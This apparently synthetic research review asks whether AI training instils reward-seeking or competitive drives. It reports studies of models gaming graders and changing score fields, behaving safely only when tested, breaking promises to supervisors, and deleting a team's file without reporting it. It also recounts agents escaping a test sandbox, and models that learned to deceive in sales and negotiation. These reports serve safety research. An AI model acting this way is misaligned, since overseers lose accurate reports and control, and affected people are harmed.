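If the grader rewards what users want, a model that seeks reward behaves like one that serves users. To tell them apart, researchers at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research changed a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards and measured how much the model's behaviour changed (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). A model counts as reward-seeking to the extent that it uses these beliefs, rather than merely encoding them.

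Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt can fail because capable models may recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user preferred. The researchers instead trained each model on roughly 9,200 invented documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers, that presented the grader's preferences as facts.

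One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. Another copy learned the reverse. The researchers then calculated

grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when users prefer them

If the shares are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. Giving the grader and users opposing preferences matters because a model that learned only about the grader's preference might otherwise assume that users shared it.

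To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, one each to please users, graders and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trying to please. The researchers' summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, also describes tests on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for higher scores, which is known as reward hacking. The average gap was 86 points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. The gap changed far less in Kimi K2.5, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

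The main experiment used copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in an RL run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later copies tended to side more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, their preferences changed comparatively little.

The researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then couldn't finish its task without it. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

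| What the model had learned about the grader | Early copy | Late copy |
|---|---|---|
| It rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| It rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The 87% rate was close to the late copy's rate before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. Its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader rewards honesty. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which models faced bad consequences unless they falsified reports to a regulator.

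Højmark and colleagues argue that adding more tasks may not remove reward-seeking, because a reward-seeker that correctly predicts the grader's preferences can score as well as an honest model on every new task. For the purpose of removing reward-seeking, then, the new tasks add only surface variety.

Højmark and colleagues describe evidence for the same conclusion from inside a model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's tests, the model represented easily exploited tasks differently from other tasks. When the researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the model evidently used this representation.

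These results are probably the best evidence that a language model can learn something that all its training tasks share. But they come mostly from one training run without the safety training that normally follows, and they cover only coding and a few tests of honesty. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the documents might have favoured one party for unrelated reasons. The method also doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that wants approval to gain influence later.

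### Cheating carries over, but not everywhere

If models acquire a general drive for reward, a model that learns to cheat in one task should look for ways to cheat in others. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) tested language models in four games, each with a different loophole. Depending on the game, a model could:

- behave safely only when it seemed to be under test;
- exaggerate how confident it was that its answers were correct;
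- copy text to raise an automatic score;
- change a score field that it could edit.

The models often learned to use these loopholes without being told to. Their performance on the intended task sometimes stayed the same or improved, so ordinary monitoring could miss the cheating. The learned strategies transferred in "structured but limited ways". Other models learned these strategies by imitating a model that cheated, and in several cases cheating was more persistent when a model had learned it through RL than through imitation.

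Limited transfer between tasks is more consistent with a kludge of motivations than with a single drive for reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* mentions an Anthropic experiment that produced a model that cheated when coding but behaved well in conversation. However, Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Anthropic published research in August on models that learned to cheat in training and later misbehaved more seriously.

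Cheating can also spread without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that had earlier seen a teammate cheat successfully, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated.

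*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that much of human motivation comes from cultural evolution, and predicts that AI motivations will change during use as models gain better memory and communicate more. Such change looks more like culture than selection, so even an accurate account of what stayed constant in training might be a poor guide to what the models do later.

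### Rewarding good behaviour in a few tasks

Models can also learn good general tendencies. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested whether rewarding good behaviour in some situations improves it in others. They created conversations that tested 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and resistance to concentrating power, in 12 areas such as health, law and engineering. In one, a director wanted brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots before an important visitor arrived. Good answers avoided updating every robot at once, since a faulty update could disable them all.

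These conversations made up 5% of one model's training data. A second model used the same amount of computing power but trained only on ordinary RL data. On new conversations of the same kind, the first model scored 0.607 and the second 0.406. The first also did better on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations, covering subjects such as deception, cheating and health, with an average improvement of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three of the declines.

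When the added conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of cheating on code. When the added data excluded health and science, the model improved on ten evaluations of physical and mental health. These results make it unlikely that the models had simply memorised good answers for each subject.

The models trained on good behaviour also kept more of it than ordinary models did after further training on inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. Jagadeesh and colleagues say more work is needed to find out why.

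A small part of the training data can therefore have a broad effect. But a grader also scored the good behaviour, so a reward-seeking model might have learned that graders reward honesty and caution, and then shown both because the evaluations looked like more grading. Resistance to harmful training is somewhat harder to explain this way, although the later tests were still evaluations. Højmark and colleagues' method could help by showing whether the models stay honest when they believe that graders reward dishonesty.

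### Similar graders, very different rates of cheating

*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, compares how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. Faisal describes one in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

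| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All of these models trained against graders. If having a grader were enough to cause frequent cheating, their cheating rates should be much closer together. Google's two models in the table differ by more than 50 points, so the variation isn't just between companies. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the UK's AI Security Institute also found that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, including alignment training, and not only on its capability.

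The exact figures are uncertain. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Low rates on these tests also don't rule out serious incidents elsewhere. Faisal reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a sealed-off cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

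Cheating is also an imperfect sign of reward-seeking. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit without thinking about the grader, and a reward-seeker will behave well if it expects good behaviour to score highly. The comparison shows that developers can train capable agents that rarely cheat in tests like these, but it doesn't show what motivates them.

### Choosing among characters from human writing

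The agents in CoinRun began with random networks and had to learn about coins and walls from scratch, whereas a language model begins RL already trained on text about people who obey, flatter, cheat and refuse. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many such characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant.

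This could explain why narrow training has broad effects. Earlier, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour et al., 2026) found the same effect in other conditions, including in reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning and in models without safety training.

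They compared the networks' internal activity before and after training, using a tool that separates this activity into features. Several features corresponded to badly behaved characters. One, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, controlled the misbehaviour most strongly and could be used to predict whether a model would show it. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

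Choosing between existing characters can take much less evidence than learning a new one. Suppose a network starts by treating the writer of a program as 1,000 times more likely to be well-meaning than malicious. If each insecure program is twice as likely to come from a malicious writer, ten of them multiply the odds of malice by

2¹⁰ = 1,024

which makes the two about equally likely. Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but it may work in a similar way.

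What a model learns from a shared feature of training may therefore depend on which character best fits the rewarded behaviour. An honest assistant fits well if the grader rewards honest answers, and that character already has many related good habits. If the grader often rewards cheating, a character who cheats may fit better. Inoculation prompting, which gives the model permission to exploit a loophole during training, could help because an assistant who does so with permission is still obedient.

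Human writing also contains many ambitious people, so starting from human characters doesn't rule out influence-seeking. It's also unclear how long these characters will keep shaping a model. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* predicts that imitation of human writing will matter less as developers use more RL, and the late copy of o3 adjusted its honesty to the grader far more than the early copy did.

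## Whether AI training contains competition and what competitive training teaches

Nearly all of a language model's training tasks have an instruction and a grader, but few have a rival. The argument from constant competition requires something like a rival, because its third premise is that doing better than others, or gaining resources or control, raises reward throughout training. Whether this is true depends on what counts as competition, and people use the word for at least four different things.

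### Four things called competition

| What people call competition | Does the policy meet it while acting? | Does beating others raise its reward? |
|---|---|---|
| The optimiser strengthens some behaviours and weakens others | No | No, except in a limited sense when scores are relative |
| Rivals act in the same episode | Yes | Yes, if they want the same thing or only one can win |
| Developers choose which model to release | Usually not, though a model may know about it | No, because the choice comes after the reward |
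| Companies compete for customers | Sometimes, after release | Only if developers turn market results into reward |

The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network, can favour some answers without teaching the network anything about rivals. In the earlier arithmetic example, when 56 replaces 54 as the answer to 7 × 8, neither answer could have scored higher by interfering with the other. Similarly, in natural selection, a plant that tolerates drought can replace one that doesn't, even if the two never affect each other. If competition gave people a drive for status, it did so because they met rivals during their lives.

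Relative scoring is a borderline case. In group relative policy optimisation, a common way to train language models, the model writes several answers to the same task. Each answer then gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

The credit an answer gets in training depends on how the other answers in its group did. Training strengthens answers with a positive advantage, meaning a reward above the group's average, and weakens those with a negative one. If one answer out of four earns 1 and the others earn 0, the successful answer is 0.75 above the average. If all four earn 1, none is above the average and training strengthens none of them.

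The model writes each answer without seeing the others in its group and can't make them worse, so the only way to outscore them is to write a better answer. This would change if several attempts shared a computer and one could delete another's files. Sabotage would then lower the group's average score and raise the saboteur's advantage, so training could reinforce it.

Competition in AI training is clearest when a model faces rivals within an episode, meaning a single attempt at a task. *SPADE* (2026) traces this practice back to TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon in the 1990s by playing against itself. It also lists recent uses with language models, including a word game called Adversarial Taboo in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Some language models therefore train against rivals, but a model that spends most of its training repairing programs or answering medical questions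 alone meets rivals in only a small part of it.

Developers choose which model to release after the rewards have been given, so beating the other candidates can't raise a model's reward in a task. A model might still care about being chosen, like the fitness-seekers Redwood Research describes, but it would have to know about the choice and reason about it.

Market competition is even further removed from training. A released model may bargain with another company's agent, but if its weights stay fixed, it learns nothing lasting from winning. Market competition becomes part of training only when developers reward a model for sales, ratings or the time users spend with it.

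So the third premise, read as a claim about rivals, is false for much AI training, though it could be true for a system trained mainly in contests.

### What agents learn when the rivals are real

An early experiment, now mostly of historical interest, showed that agents can learn to attack without any reward for attacking. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues trained pairs of small networks on a game called Gathering. Agents earned a reward of 1 for each apple they collected, and the apples grew back after a delay. Agents could fire a beam at each other, and two hits removed a rival from the game for a while.

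Hitting a rival earned no reward, but it left more apples for the attacker. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often if apples grew back slowly or if a hit removed the rival for a long time. They fired less when apples were plentiful, because removing a rival had no benefit if apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them.

Larger networks attacked more in Gathering, because aiming the beam is harder than picking apples. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves could earn more by catching prey together, and larger networks cooperated more. In both games, larger networks were better at learning the harder profitable behaviour. The attack rates were measured in the conditions the agents trained in, so they don't show whether agents trained with scarce apples would keep attacking when apples were plentiful.

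Later work found that a permanent contest doesn't teach every agent to dominate. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained groups of six agents that met in random pairs and chose to play "hawk" or "dove". The table shows the reward for each choice:

| | Rival plays dove | Rival plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays dove | 0 | −2 |
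| Agent plays hawk | 5 | −10 |

In the hawk-dove game, an agent does best to attack a rival that will yield and to yield otherwise. Groups of agents settled into pecking orders, in which one member of each pair attacked and the other yielded. Chance seems to have decided the rankings, since 300 groups produced 248 different pecking orders.

High rank always earned more than low rank in this game, which is the kind of constant relation that the argument about human status relies on. Yet agents learned to yield as often as to attack, and an agent at the bottom learned to yield to everyone. What they learned also depended on recognising each other, since the pecking order weakened when Rachum and colleagues added noise to the signal that identified an opponent.

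Rachum and colleagues found that a pecking order could persist after most of its members were replaced. When four untrained agents joined two experienced ones, the newcomers typically reproduced about 80% of the relationships among the four agents they replaced. But the researchers tested the agents only in the game used for training, so we don't know whether a high-ranking agent would try to dominate in a different game.

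Variety among opponents can even lead competing agents to cooperate. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect in each of 100 rounds. The agents do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but either one gains by defecting in any single round.

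Agents that trained only against another learning agent ended up defecting. Other agents spent half their episodes against fixed strategies chosen at random and were not told which kind of opponent they faced. These agents learned to cooperate.

Agents trained against varied opponents cooperated because they put pressure on each other, not because they had become kind. An agent that meets many strategies learns to work out what its opponent is doing and adapt during the episode. An opponent can exploit this by steering the agent into cooperating on unfair terms, which Weis and colleagues call extortion. When two agents both adapt and both try to extort, each pushes the other towards cooperation. If agents learned at the start of an episode whom they were facing, they no longer needed to adapt in this way and went back to defecting.

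This result fits poorly with the simple version of the argument, in which variety removes everything except the drive to win. The payoffs stayed the same while the opponents varied, and the agents stopped defecting. However, both players can gain from cooperation in this game, unlike in chess or a contest for a single contract.

### Training language models to win

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win sales, votes and attention. Each model wrote two messages about a product description, a candidate's biography or a news article. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people choosing between the two messages, and training reinforced the one that the majority preferred. In a version called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of each message.

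GPT-4o then checked the messages for misrepresentation or disinformation. These are the results with text feedback:

| Task | Model | Wins against the untrained model | Misleading messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% and 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% and 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% and 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% and 6.4% |
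| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% and 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% and 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. The sales improvement also carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

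The best-known figures from this work, a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, appear together in the abstract but come from different training methods. Without text feedback, Llama's sales gain was 6.3 points and deception rose 5.7%. With text feedback, the gain was 5.9 points and deception rose 14.0%, from 2.3% of sales pitches to 2.6%.

Some of the changes are small enough to be noise. Qwen produced about nine misleading sales pitches out of 1,024 before training and 13 afterwards. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies. Misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18.0% on average and populist language in elections by 19.3%, but election disinformation did not change on average.

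More importantly for the third premise, the models never interacted with a competitor. The same model wrote both messages and didn't see one while writing the other, so this is another case of relative scoring. The models learned what appealed to an audience that couldn't check the facts. A seller with no competitors could learn to exaggerate in the same way if customers rewarded it. To show that competition was responsible, El and Zou would have needed to compare this training with training on ratings of one message at a time.

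In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), each episode had a real counterpart, with a buyer and a seller exchanging messages and price offers. If the seller would accept $1 for a bag of rice and the buyer would pay $2, both benefit from any price in between, but each has a reason to mislead the other about its limit.

Training Qwen3-8B to maximise its own profit made it a stronger but less honest bargainer. When buyer and seller trained together, they became aggressive rather than settling on an even split. The results favoured the seller, and the total gain fell below that of untrained agents. A deal in this game creates the same total gain at any price, so the trained agents must have lost more value to failed negotiations.

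However, models can be dishonest before any training of this kind. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tested five models without further training, scoring them from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness. Sellers scored between 1.04 and 1.25 when they knew the buyer's limit but the buyer didn't know theirs. The less informed buyers still got the better deals.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for contracts and then rewrite their own instructions after seeing how they and their rivals had behaved. The models' weights didn't change. In the version that allowed deception, one model's win rate rose from 12% to 56%, and it made more deceptive claims.

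In Ying and colleagues' experiments, agents that had not yet revised their instructions, and had no permission to deceive, already did so in 84% to 94% of single-round sessions. Competition therefore seems to have refined deception more than it created it, although Ying and colleagues conclude that competition makes deception emerge. They also report that deceptive strategies carried over to unfamiliar tasks better than honest ones. If this holds up, it fits the argument about constant competition better, since a strategy that works in many contests is more likely to outlast any one of them.

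Not every experiment finds that such incentives increase lying. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), training that favoured the company over the customer didn't significantly increase deception, and training for honesty reduced it. Another kind of training made lies more successful without clearly making them more frequent, so counting lies can miss part of the effect. The experiments covered only a few models.

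Models can also behave like rivals without being trained to compete. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put two agents with little energy left next to each other in a simulated world with no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials and two Gemini 2.5 models in 50%, while GPT-4.1 and two Claude models never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials.

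These are older models, and there were very few trials. Calling the situation a game also reduced GPT-4o's attacks to 17%. Still, the agents may have learned from human writing how characters behave when food runs out. An experiment that finds rivalry after competitive training has to rule out the possibility that the rivalry was there before the training.

### Whether something that did not evolve can want to dominate

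The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that AI systems won't want to take over. In their view, intelligence helps an agent reach its goals but doesn't supply them. Animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI systems never went through.

Zador and LeCun point out that female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either, but males sometimes fight over females. These examples support the claim that intelligence alone doesn't produce a drive to dominate. They also suggest that competition produces one, and an artificial agent can face competition in training without having evolved.

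Another AI researcher, Dan Hendrycks, argues that AI systems do undergo natural selection. The biologist Richard Lewontin's definition requires only that individuals vary, that some survive and reproduce more than others, and that offspring inherit the relevant traits. AI systems vary, companies keep and copy the successful ones, and new systems inherit features from old ones. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and countries to produce selfish, power-seeking AI, because natural selection usually favours selfishness.

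Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions. Breeders often kill dogs that attack people, or keep those dogs from reproducing, so many breeds have become meek and obedient. The result of selection depends on who is selecting and what they want. A breeder can also want aggression, and a military developer could deliberately select dangerous AI, so human control over selection doesn't make the result safe.

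AI development also differs from natural selection in that companies copy ideas from unrelated systems and redesign whole systems at once, while evolution mostly works through small changes passed from parents to offspring. On this view, selection on AI would most closely resemble natural selection if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power and money over many generations. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be very dangerous.

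They do not think market competition has the same effect. Flying and nuclear power became safer in competitive industries because customers and regulators punished accidents. They concede that AI can go wrong in many more ways and that developers understand it less well. But breeders produced tame animals without knowing anything about DNA, though some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

The comparison with dogs works best for traits that a breeder can see. In Gathering, the researchers completely controlled the reward and gave none for attacking, yet attacks spread because they brought more apples. El and Zou's audience chose persuasive messages, some of which were false. In both cases people designed the selection deliberately, but it also favored behavior they hadn't chosen.

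Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI that hides its selfishness from its breeders. They object that the AI must already be selfish to have a reason to hide, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair reply to an argument about selection between generations of models. But if competitive tasks gave a model some selfishness during training, hiding it could help the model survive selection by developers.

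In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that an intelligent agent able to set subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. This is instrumental convergence, which doesn't require evolution, so removing competition from training wouldn't prevent it. But wanting to finish a task doesn't imply wanting to outdo others, and such an agent would have no reason to protect itself once survival stopped helping with the task.

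### The missing experiment

None of these experiments changes the variety of tasks and the amount of competition separately. Doing so would require six groups of agents, which train on either a few similar tasks or many different ones. Within each level of variety, competition would take one of three forms:

- **Constant:** outdoing another agent raises reward in every task.
- **Varying:** outdoing another agent raises reward in some tasks and lowers it in others.
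- **Absent:** the agent always works alone.

Afterwards, all the agents would face a new task, such as delivering parcels, in which only deliveries earn reward. They could also collect spare fuel, lock a gate that others use or block another agent's path. Each of these actions would take a little time and earn no reward, so an agent whose only goal is to make deliveries should avoid them once it has learned the task.

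The two readings of the human case, one based on varied habitats and the other on constant competition, predict different results:

| Training | If variety is the cause | If constant competition is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Few tasks, constant competition | Narrow habits, little general influence-seeking | A drive to outdo others, perhaps tied to familiar methods |
| Few tasks, varying competition | Narrow habits, little general influence-seeking | Competing only when there are signs that it pays |
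| Few tasks, no competition | Narrow habits, little general influence-seeking | No drive to outdo others |
| Many tasks, constant competition | A general drive for resources and control | A general drive to outdo others by whatever means |
| Many tasks, varying competition | A general drive for resources and control | Competing only when there are signs that it pays |
| Many tasks, no competition | A general drive for resources and control | No drive to outdo others |

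Humans had both variety and competition, so the most informative groups are the agents that trained alone on many tasks and the agents that competed constantly on a few.

The drive to seek influence might also need both many tasks and constant competition. Suppose that 60% of agents trained with both seek influence in the test, compared with 20% in every other group. Competition then adds 40 percentage points when there are many tasks and nothing when there are few. Variety would also add nothing without constant competition, so it would be wrong to attribute the drive to either cause alone.

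Work on prestige suggests another explanation, that people came to want status because they always benefited from being useful to others. To test this, researchers could add a group of agents trained on many tasks in which helping others always raises reward. If this explanation is right, these agents should look for ways to be useful in the new task, even when helping earns no reward.

The test would have to measure hoarding and rivalry separately, because the agents that collected useless keys had learned to do so without a rival. Resources should also be equally scarce in every group, since otherwise a difference between the groups might come from scarcity rather than competition. In the solitary tasks, for example, apples could disappear as fast as a rival would have taken them.

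Changing only the opponents, as Weis and colleagues did, would not be enough for the varying groups. Agents with many tasks may also need longer training, since Paren found that more varied data can delay learning a difficult feature. Each group should contain many separately trained agents, because Lange and Sprekeler's networks sometimes learned opposite strategies under identical conditions.

Small networks trained from scratch would avoid the influence of human writing. With language models, researchers would have to run the test before and after training and compare the changes. *GameSmith* (2026) already scales up zero-sum self-play, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, by generating new games. This training is close to that of the group with many tasks and constant competition, so much of the remaining work would be to build solitary and mixed versions of the same games.
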